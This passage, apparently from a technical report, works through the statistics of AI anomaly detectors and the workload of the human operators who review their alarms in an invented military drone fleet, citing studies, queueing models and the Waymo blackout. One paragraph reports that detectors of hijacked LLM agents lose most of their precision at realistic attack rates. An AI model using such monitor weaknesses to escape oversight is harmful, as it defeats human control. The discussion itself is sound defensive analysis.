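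He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and the exact requirement depends on it, but his argument has held up well. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that machine-learning detectors had improved only nominally, with most false alarm rates still around 1 in 100 and rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that its detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives on live data than expected, and attributes the unexpected number to the base rate.

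Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 10% misread their results by ignoring the base rate. But 77% of the papers' authors who answered a survey agreed that this problem occurs frequently in security papers. More than half of the 30 papers at least partly used inappropriate performance measures, which can hide the problem from readers.

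Newer detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined software that looks for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In eleven earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked and 0.4% when 0.1% were. That 0.1% attack rate is still twice the fleet's base rate.

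The same detector's false alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless session, at 12% for easy ones and 39% for ones designed to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were easy and 3.9% if all were difficult. Similarly, a drone could raise several times as many false alarms on a day over muddy trucks under nets as on a day over clean ones, with the same detector and the same number of attacks.

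### An unknown and moving base rate

A real commander, unlike the invented fleet's, does not know how many inputs the enemy has manipulated. Alarm counts are a poor guide because, with about 200 false alarms a day, the count would typically vary by 14 in either direction by chance. If the enemy doubled its manipulated inputs from 10 to 20, the detector would raise nine more alarms, which could easily go unnoticed. Confirmed cases give only a minimum, because they leave out attacks the detector missed.

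The base rate also depends on the enemy's decisions. It can jump within days if an army starts printing a successful pattern on all its trucks. If the detector starts to catch the pattern, the army may stop using it, which lowers the detector's precision. Arp and colleagues warn that changes in an adversary's behaviour can alter the ratio between classes and make a fielded detector less accurate.

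*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with fraud by synthetic voice and video, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. A commander needs this range because precision depends heavily on how often attacks occur. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the fleet's precision would be 0.4% at one manipulated input a day, 4.3% at ten and 31% at a hundred.

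Precision also varies by location. Suppose eight of the ten manipulated inputs come from a sector near the front with 2,000 detections a day, and the other two are among the 18,000 detections elsewhere. Precision is then 27% near the front and 1% elsewhere, even though every drone runs the same software.

### Many frames of one truck

A detector that reported every suspicious frame, instead of every suspicious sighting, would produce far more alarms. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested simple anomaly detectors on footage from fixed surveillance cameras. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, they raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. Much of this came from moving detectors to scenes they had not learned, where they did no better than chance, but the median was still 26,406 in familiar scenes. Better detectors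 would lower the count, as would grouping frames into events, so these figures do not predict the false alarm rate of a military system.

Frames of the same object are not independent evidence, so grouping them requires care. Suppose a truck's score has a likelihood ratio of 2 in each of ten frames. If the frames were independent, the ratios would multiply to 1,024, and the chance of manipulation would rise from 0.05% to 34%. But if all ten frames show the same camouflage net from the same angle, they repeat one piece of evidence, so the combined ratio stays near 2 and the chance is about 0.1%.

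Treating errors as independent can also make a rule such as "alarm on three of five looks" seem better than it is. Suppose 0.5% of ordinary vehicles carry a net that triggers the detector at every look, and the rest trigger it at random in 0.5% of looks. The false alarm rate for a single look is then about 1%. The rule removes nearly all the random alarms but none of those caused by nets, so the rate falls only to 0.5%, rather than the roughly 0.001% expected if errors were independent. The fleet would still get about 100 false alarms a day.

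An alarm for each track is still much better than an alarm for each frame, because the operator gets one case instead of hundreds of near-copies. But the system should flag a track only after repeated frame alarms, as in the tracking test. If a single suspicious frame were enough, and each truck appeared in 100 frames, random errors alone would flag 39% of ordinary trucks. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that false alarms built up in a similar way when software tested incoming data every day for a month. A standard correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, cut the false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive.

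### A second check on flagged inputs

A two-stage alarm uses a sensitive first check to select inputs and a slower, stricter second check to examine them. Suppose the fleet's first check catches 95% of manipulated inputs and flags 5% of ordinary ones. On average, it passes on 9.5 real cases and 1,000 false ones a day. For each flagged input, the drone films the object from another side and runs a different test, which keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

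| | Real cases a day | False cases a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05% |
| After the first check | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |

The pair has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, close to the 0.045% that a single detector would need. It requires about 50 extra looks per drone in a ten-hour day. At 30 seconds each, they take an average of two and a half minutes per hour.

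This result depends on the second check keeping only 1% of the first check's false alarms. The ordinary inputs that reach the second check are not typical, because the first has already wrongly flagged them. If nets and mud trigger false alarms in both checks, the second might keep 20% instead, leaving about 200 false alarms and bringing precision back to 4.3%. The second check should therefore use evidence that the first did not, such as another sensor, another angle or a test of the object's motion. Testers should measure its performance on inputs that the first check has flagged.

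*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Mu, 2024) presents such a system for self-driving cars. The first stage compares the object detector's output with its output half a second earlier. If the two differ too much, the second stage looks for the pixels responsible and masks them. For large patches, the first stage had a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 83% in a test where half the videos were attacked. That works out to flagging nearly 20% of clean frames. In the fleet, this would mean about 3,900 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.2%. Mu accepts a high false alarm rate at this stage because the second stage often finds nothing to mask in a clean frame. The test was small and used digitally added patches.

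US missile warning is a much older example of staged alarms. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that officers held 3,703 routine conferences about their displays between January 1979 and June 1980. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack and five to assess a threat, but never reached the final stage, a missile attack conference. In November 1979, a training tape made the warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the raw satellite data and separate radars, and within minutes found no sign of an attack. They needed these other sources because checking the same computers' output again would have shown the same attack.

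### Different thresholds for different places and times

When the base rate differs between sectors, the likelihood-ratio formula gives each sector its own threshold. For the detector with the two bell curves, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold on L is 2.5 near the front, where 8 of 2,000 inputs are manipulated, and 90 elsewhere, where 2 of 18,000 are.

| | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
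|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 20 everywhere | 6.9 | 125 |
| 2.5 near the front, 90 elsewhere | 8.1 | 95 |

Separate thresholds catch more attacks with fewer false alarms, but the gain depends on correctly guessing where the attacks are. At the quiet sector's threshold of 90, this detector catches only half of attacks, so if the enemy moved all ten daily attacks there, it would catch five a day instead of seven. A force can limit this risk by setting a minimum detection rate for every sector, whatever its estimated base rate.

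Thresholds that change over time need a rule for which inputs can change them. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts robot failures and keeps adjusting its threshold. When the monitor learned only from successful runs, it flagged 94% of failing runs and 8% of successful ones. When it learned from every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failing runs because it had learned to treat failure as normal. Even when it learned only from successful runs, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. A military detector that adjusted its threshold to every input could likewise learn to accept an enemy's patches, so only inputs that someone has confirmed as ordinary should loosen the threshold.

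A force can also raise the base rate by choosing when to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. Suppose people propose 400 of the fleet's detections as targets each day, and four of those, or 1%, are manipulated. The original detector, which catches 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, then reaches a precision of 48%. Checking only proposed targets suits decoys and civilian vehicles labelled as military, which do harm when someone proposes them as targets. It does not help against a patch that hides a launcher, because nobody proposes a target that the system has not reported.

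## Working out how many referrals the operators can handle

Each alarm sent to an operator joins a queue with all the other open referrals. The detector from the previous section, with its 1% false alarm rate, raises about 209 alarms in the fleet's ten-hour day. Suppose one operator handles them all and takes an average of two minutes on each. The referrals then take up 418 minutes of a 600-minute shift, so the operator's utilisation, the share of time spent on referrals, is 70%. Even with three hours of the shift free, the average referral would wait about 4.6 minutes before the operator opened it.

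### Why referrals wait when the operator has time to spare

Alarms come in clumps with gaps between them, and the operator can't use the idle time in a gap to work on alarms that haven't arrived yet. If alarms were evenly spaced, one would arrive every 2.9 minutes and the operator would usually finish it before the next.

The simplest queue model, M/M/1, captures this. (The two Ms stand for "memoryless" and the 1 for a single operator.) Alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ. Handling times vary at random around a mean s, with many short cases and a few long ones. Utilisation is ρ = λ × s. Over a long period, the queue grows from n open cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back, which makes each queue length ρ times as likely as the one before it:

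P(n + 1) = ρ × P(n), so P(n) = (1 − ρ) × ρⁿ.

The average number of open cases is then ρ/(1 − ρ). A new referral has to wait for all of them, at s minutes each, so the mean wait is

W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

With a mean handling time s of 2 minutes and utilisation ρ of 0.697, a new referral has an average of 2.3 cases ahead of it and waits an average of 4.6 minutes. Handling takes another 2 minutes, so the operator answers after 6.6 minutes on average. A truck moving at 10 metres a second covers nearly 4 kilometres in that time.

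| Alarms in ten hours | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 209 | 70% | 4.6 minutes |
| 240 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 270 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 285 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 297 | 99% | 198 minutes |

Waits rise steeply near full load because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the fraction of the operator's time that is spare. Going from 270 alarms to 285 halves that fraction and roughly doubles the wait. At 300 alarms the average wait keeps growing. The last rows are for a queue that runs for many days, so waits would be shorter in a single shift that starts with no backlog.

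The requirement outlined earlier for a surveillance drone gave the operator two minutes to answer. In this model, with one operator and late cases kept in the queue, the chance that an answer takes longer than t is e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s). For two minutes, that chance is 74%.

Each referral also delays the ones behind it. At 70% utilisation, one extra referral adds about 20 minutes of waiting in total, including 4.6 minutes of its own. The total is 6 minutes at 50% utilisation and more than three hours at 90%. The referral penalty in Chow's rule should therefore rise as the queue gets longer.

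Staffing and the alarm threshold have to be set together. The hypothetical detector in the previous section raised about 843 alarms a day at its most sensitive setting, which would take four operators to handle with utilisation near 70%. At the middle setting, with 132 alarms a day, one operator would be busy 44% of the time, but the detector would catch 69% of attacks instead of 90%.

### What the simple model leaves out

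The M/M/1 model assumes a constant average rate of alarms. Suppose a muddy convoy under nets drives through the area and 60 of the day's 209 alarms arrive within one hour. The operator clears 30 in that hour, and the last of the remaining 30 waits about an hour. If the other 149 alarms are spread evenly over the rest of the day, the backlog takes more than two more hours to clear. Utilisation over the whole day is still 70%, so the daily average would not show this backlog.

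The model can also overestimate the wait. If every case took exactly two minutes, the mean wait would halve to 2.3 minutes, because no long cases would hold up the queue.

The time an operator needs for each case can also depend on how busy that operator has been. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, a 2019 survey, describes models of this effect. Even a small slowdown matters near full load. If a tired operator needs 2.4 minutes per case instead of 2, utilisation rises to 84% and the mean wait to about 12 minutes. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) proposes scheduled rest. When utilisation u passes a limit, the system suggests a break of τ × log(u/u_opt), where u_opt is the best level for that operator and τ sets how quickly the measure of utilisation falls. Operators can't handle cases while resting, so a plan that relies on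 breaks needs more people.

According to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), operators perform worse at very low workloads as well as very high ones, because people with nothing to do lose track of the situation. This is a reason not to staff for the busiest hour of the year, since operators would then be idle the rest of the time.

### How many drones one operator can supervise

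Planners often start from a ratio of vehicles to people, which researchers call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it works well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. Fan-out is

FO = NT/IT + 1,

where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. An equivalent form is (NT + IT)/IT. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, divides the average interval between a drone's requests by the interaction time, which comes to the same thing if the interval includes the interaction itself.

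With ten minutes of neglect time and two of interaction time, fan-out is six drones per operator. The operator deals with each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again. This works only if the drones need attention in strict rotation. It also keeps the operator busy 100% of the time, and at that load a queue of referrals arriving at random would keep growing.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people supervising several drones, corrected the formula by adding waiting time WT to the interaction time:

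FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

With the 4.6-minute wait, an operator can supervise 10/6.6 + 1, or about 2.5 drones, instead of six. The waiting time also includes the delay before an operator notices that a drone needs help, so an operator who loses track of the situation can supervise fewer drones.

The 2.5 is only a rough guide, because the wait depends on the number of drones. The 4.6-minute wait applies to the fleet of twenty, whose drones each raise about one alarm an hour. A waiting drone may also raise no further requests. In a simple model that assumes this, six drones with ten minutes of neglect time would wait 2.8 minutes on average and keep the operator busy 81% of the time, while three drones would wait about 45 seconds. Planners should therefore calculate the wait for each group size they are considering.

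*FleetScape* shows how to measure the times used to calculate fan-out. In pilot trials, the researchers timed people handling drones that needed a take-off command, a new route, or manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. A request for manual control took 38 seconds to handle, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every request took that long, fan-out would be about seven drones per operator. The researchers averaged over all three kinds of request and chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their main study.

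### Experiments with fleets and swarms

*GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, and that DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each. Much higher ratios of robots to operators exist. DARPA's CODE programme then let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or satellite navigation. Its OFFSET programme planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

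During the OFFSET programme's final field exercise, at a US Army urban training site, one team estimated its commander's workload from physiological and other measurements. *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?*, by Julie Adams and colleagues, reports that the estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. The result is encouraging for swarms, although one commander's performance is weak evidence of how others would cope.

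"One person" also leaves out many of the people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander planned the mission but did not directly command the robots.

A swarm can be large because one order can move many robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if people control it as a group, but that alerts and interruptions increase workload. Referrals are interruptions, and the operator has to judge each one on its own evidence. A single order can send 50 robots to search a street, but if one robot flags a truck and the operator decides it is carrying a harmless net, that decision doesn't resolve referrals from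 the other 49.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) recorded heart rate and skin response in 18 volunteers who directed robots. Both measures rose when resources were missing and the volunteers had to find alternatives, but stayed comparatively stable when the robots could carry out a task at once. A ratio measured when tasks go to plan may therefore no longer hold when many inputs look strange.

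The design of a request also affects how long it waits for an operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to help automated vehicles through road works. Under every design, stopped vehicles went unattended for longer on average as the number of requests rose. The average wait was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

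Without public figures from military systems, the best recent ratio of operators to machines comes from robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents respond to requests from the cars' software, which can reject their advice, and do not watch the cars continuously. This is close to the arrangement for a flagged military input. The agents faced a surge in requests in December 2025.

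### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks in its early deployment, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes them as effective during smaller outages.

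Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose markedly above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions with failed signals, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

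Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car really needed the help. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well, but the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total.

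SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new trips did not clear the cars already on the street. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a third delayed a city bus or tram by 41 minutes. The agency believes its records undercount such cases because staff put emergency work before paperwork.

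First responders who wanted a car moved had a separate number for urgent cases, but they also had to wait when nobody was free to answer it. City dispatchers called this Waymo hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Staff called about the ambulance at 5.28 p.m. At 5.55 they asked again when a field team would come.

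Experts largely agreed on the cause. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). A Stanford CIS commentary noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. Agents cannot follow such an order if they see each request as a separate case.

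A ratio such as one agent for 43 cars works only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose each of the 43 cars needs 30 seconds of help every half hour, which keeps the agent busy 72% of the time. If ten of them reach a dark district and start needing help every three minutes, the agent has more than twice as much work as one person can do. These rates are invented because the real ones are secret. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

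Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company described a triage system for operational problems but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet. It also would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

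These fixes deal with dark signals, but other events can cause a surge. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for stronger rules, including a working override for public safety staff, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026. Waymo had told the regulator in January that the December event raised no issue that needed new rules. In August the regulator approved the company's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

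### Deferring cases under a workload limit

When operators can't take every case, the system has to choose which ones to send them. Chow's rule uses only the model's confidence. Learning to defer also estimates how likely each operator is to get a case right, then assigns the case to the operator or model most likely to do so. Without a workload limit, it would send every case to a single excellent operator.

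Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add the limit. Their method, DeCCaF, trains a classifier and a separate model that predicts whether a given expert will judge a given case correctly. For each batch of cases, a solver then looks for the assignment that maximises

Σ P(decision-maker a is right on case i) × A(i, a),

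where A(i, a) is 1 if case i goes to decision-maker a and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each expert gets only as many cases as that expert can handle. To allow for errors with different costs, the training gives more weight to expensive ones.

Assigning a whole batch of cases together can produce more right answers than sending each case in turn to the best available operator. Suppose Ana and Ben can take one case each. On the first case, Ana has a 95% chance of being right and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana has 90% and Ben 60%. If Ana takes the first case and Ben the second, the expected number of right answers is 1.55. If they swap cases, it is 1.80.

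Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, which a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts shared roughly equally. Across six combinations of alert rate and error cost, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one combination, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a method that fills the best analyst's capacity first, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF was significantly better than the fill-up method in five combinations. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of who would be right were unreliable.

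The gain is useful but small, and a military unit would have trouble getting it. The expertise model learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, all with known correct answers. The fleet's single operator would see that many alarms in two weeks, but only about 126 would be real, and the unit would never find out whether many of the alarms were real or false. The analysts were simulated, so the study doesn't show how tired people behave. The solver works on batches, and a drone's alarm may need an answer before a batch fills.

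Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all cases, because the availability of experts can change. Some earlier methods train it only for the cases it will keep, which makes it weakest on those it usually defers. Training on all cases also suits military systems, because a drone whose radio link fails, or whose operator has forty cases waiting, has to rely on the model for the inputs it would normally refer.

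### Triage, deadlines, pooling and batching

Triage by consequence changes the order of the queue without adding staff. Suppose a fifth of the 209 alarms concern vehicles that someone has proposed as targets, and the operator always takes those next. Their mean wait falls from 4.6 minutes to 1.6, while the mean wait for the others rises to 5.3. The benefit shrinks if people label too many alarms as urgent. If half are urgent, those wait 2.1 minutes on average and the rest wait 7. Triage is most valuable in an overload, because the operator still reaches urgent cases while the others pile up.

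Researchers have compared other ways to order the queue, such as taking the shortest job first. That lowers the average wait but would favour easy cases over dangerous ones. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that learn whether to join the queue, given its current state. A drone could do the same, taking another look by itself when the operator is busy.

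A deadline with a stated default keeps old cases from blocking new ones. If referrals leave the queue after two minutes unopened, 24% of them get the default. That is about 51 a day, including on average two of the nine real attacks. The share falls to 13% with a five-minute deadline and 5% with a ten-minute one. The default therefore determines the outcome of a substantial number of cases and needs as much thought as the operator's instructions. Marking a vehicle as unidentified and keeping it off the target list protects civilians but risks losing track of a hidden launcher. Waymo's cars defaulted to standing still, which held up the ambulance.

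Pooling operators so that they share one queue shortens waits. If two fleets like this one each have their own operator, referrals wait 4.6 minutes on average. If the two operators share a queue, the mean wait falls to 1.9 minutes at the same utilisation, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. With four fleets and four operators sharing a queue, the mean wait is about 40 seconds. Pooling is the cheapest improvement for ordinary days, though every operator has to know every area. It helps much less when one cause, such as a snowstorm or a deliberate flood of alarms, affects all the fleets at once.

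Batching suits alarms that share a common cause. Suppose snow triggers 100 of the 209 alarms, and the system shows them to the operator in ten groups of ten, at four minutes a group. The day's work falls from 418 minutes to 258, and utilisation from 70% to 43%. Waymo's blackout marking similarly replaces many decisions about single junctions with one about a region. The risk is that the operator approves a manipulated truck as quickly as the other images in a snowy group. The operator should be able to take any image out of a group, and vehicles proposed as targets should never be grouped.

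## Giving the operator what is needed to judge a referred case

A referral helps only if the operator is more likely than the system to be right. Chow's rule accounts for this by referring a label when its chance of being right is below 1 − R/E − h, where R/E is the penalty for a referral relative to that for an error and h is the operator's error rate.

The value of h has to come from referred cases, because people who do well on ordinary images may do much worse on the ones a model finds hard. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model decided whether each photograph showed an animal and referred the 1% it was least sure about. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on a general set of photographs. On the referred photographs, 198 paid participants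 who knew nothing about the model's output were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this gap may be due to differences between the volunteers and the paid participants.

If an error costs 100 and a referral costs 2, an operator who is right 96.1% of the time should receive every case in which the model's label has less than a 94% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 56% with the human accuracy measured on referred photographs. The test set was designed so that the model was right on half of the photographs, so keeping its labels would cost an average of 50 per photograph, while referring them all would cost 43.6. Referral still lowers the cost, but a planner who assumed 96.1% accuracy would have expected it to fall to 5.9.

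### Telling the operator that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a referral affects participants' answers. Each participant judged 80 referred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The message could mention that the model had deferred, give the model's label, do both or do neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The last column is calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

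| | Model's label hidden | Model's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Participant knows that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people only that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. At a cost of 100 per error, this saves an average of 3.5 per photograph, more than the referral costs in this example. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but did not test this.

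Showing the label did harm because wrong labels influenced participants more than correct ones. Seeing only the label raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had labelled correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to a worse-than-guessing 41.9%, on those it had labelled incorrectly. Participants already tended to agree with the model's correct labels, so those labels had less room to help. Participants were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

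Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern with every dataset or level of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the survey also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the combination of messages affected them somewhat differently. A force would have to repeat the test with its own operators and images. Until then, a sensible default is to tell operators that the model deferred but hide its label until they have given a first answer.

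### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong label or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded.

The largest experiment on this bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. After they answered, most received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

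Participants changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the predicted chance of a change was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for people with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. This supports the researchers' theory that a little knowledge of AI encourages people to rely on it. But a changed answer isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, which is close to guessing, so many of them had good reason to accept help.

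Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only those trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

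This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were students identifying drawings of aircraft for a small course bonus, with no lives at stake.

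The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates how much people distrust AI. The paper describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

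Participants in both experiments answered before they saw any advice, which may have protected them. The Maven targeter who kept clicking "accept" saw the machine's suggestion first.

Rejecting a correct machine output can be just as deadly. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

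### Distrust after many false alarms

The operator in the invented fleet sees about 22 false alarms for every real one. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it does not. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed problems reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who kept a moving target centred on a screen while an imperfect aid helped them watch for equipment failures. Misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicts, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. People who had seen many false alarms responded less readily to an alarm and spent more effort checking the equipment when there was no alarm.

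In a related experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared pilots of simulated drones who had no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60% reliable and prone either to false alerts or to misses (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). They tracked where the pilots looked while flying and searching the ground, and report results consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

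An operator who receives a referral must judge two machine outputs, the object detector's label and the anomaly detector's alarm. An operator who trusts the label too much or the alarm too little will make the same mistake of accepting the label on a manipulated truck. Training that simply teaches operators to distrust AI could therefore make them ignore the alarm as well.

### Missing rare targets

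People also miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments, listed in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards.

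People miss very rare types even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A new adversarial patch could be that rare even among referred images.

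In the fleet, nine of the 209 daily referrals (4.3%) are real. If the operator missed 30% of the real ones, the force would catch 6.3 of the day's ten manipulated inputs instead of nine. With the two-stage alarm described earlier, almost half the referrals are real, and at the 7% miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues measured for common targets, the force would catch 8.4. These miss rates come from a different task, so they only illustrate the size of the effect, but they suggest that removing false alarms helps the operator spot real cases as well as saving time.

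The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempted remedies, including slower answers and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) had more success with test cases spread through the work, each followed by feedback, but the benefit depended on practising with the same kind of target. An operator who practises on printed patches may therefore not get better at spotting decoys. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

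If the fleet adds 20 known manipulated images to the day's 209 referrals, the share of referrals with manipulation, real or test, rises from 4.3% to about 13%, and the mean wait rises from 4.6 to 6.4 minutes. The system has to remove each test image after the operator answers so that it never enters the record of real vehicles.

### Attention and fatigue during a shift

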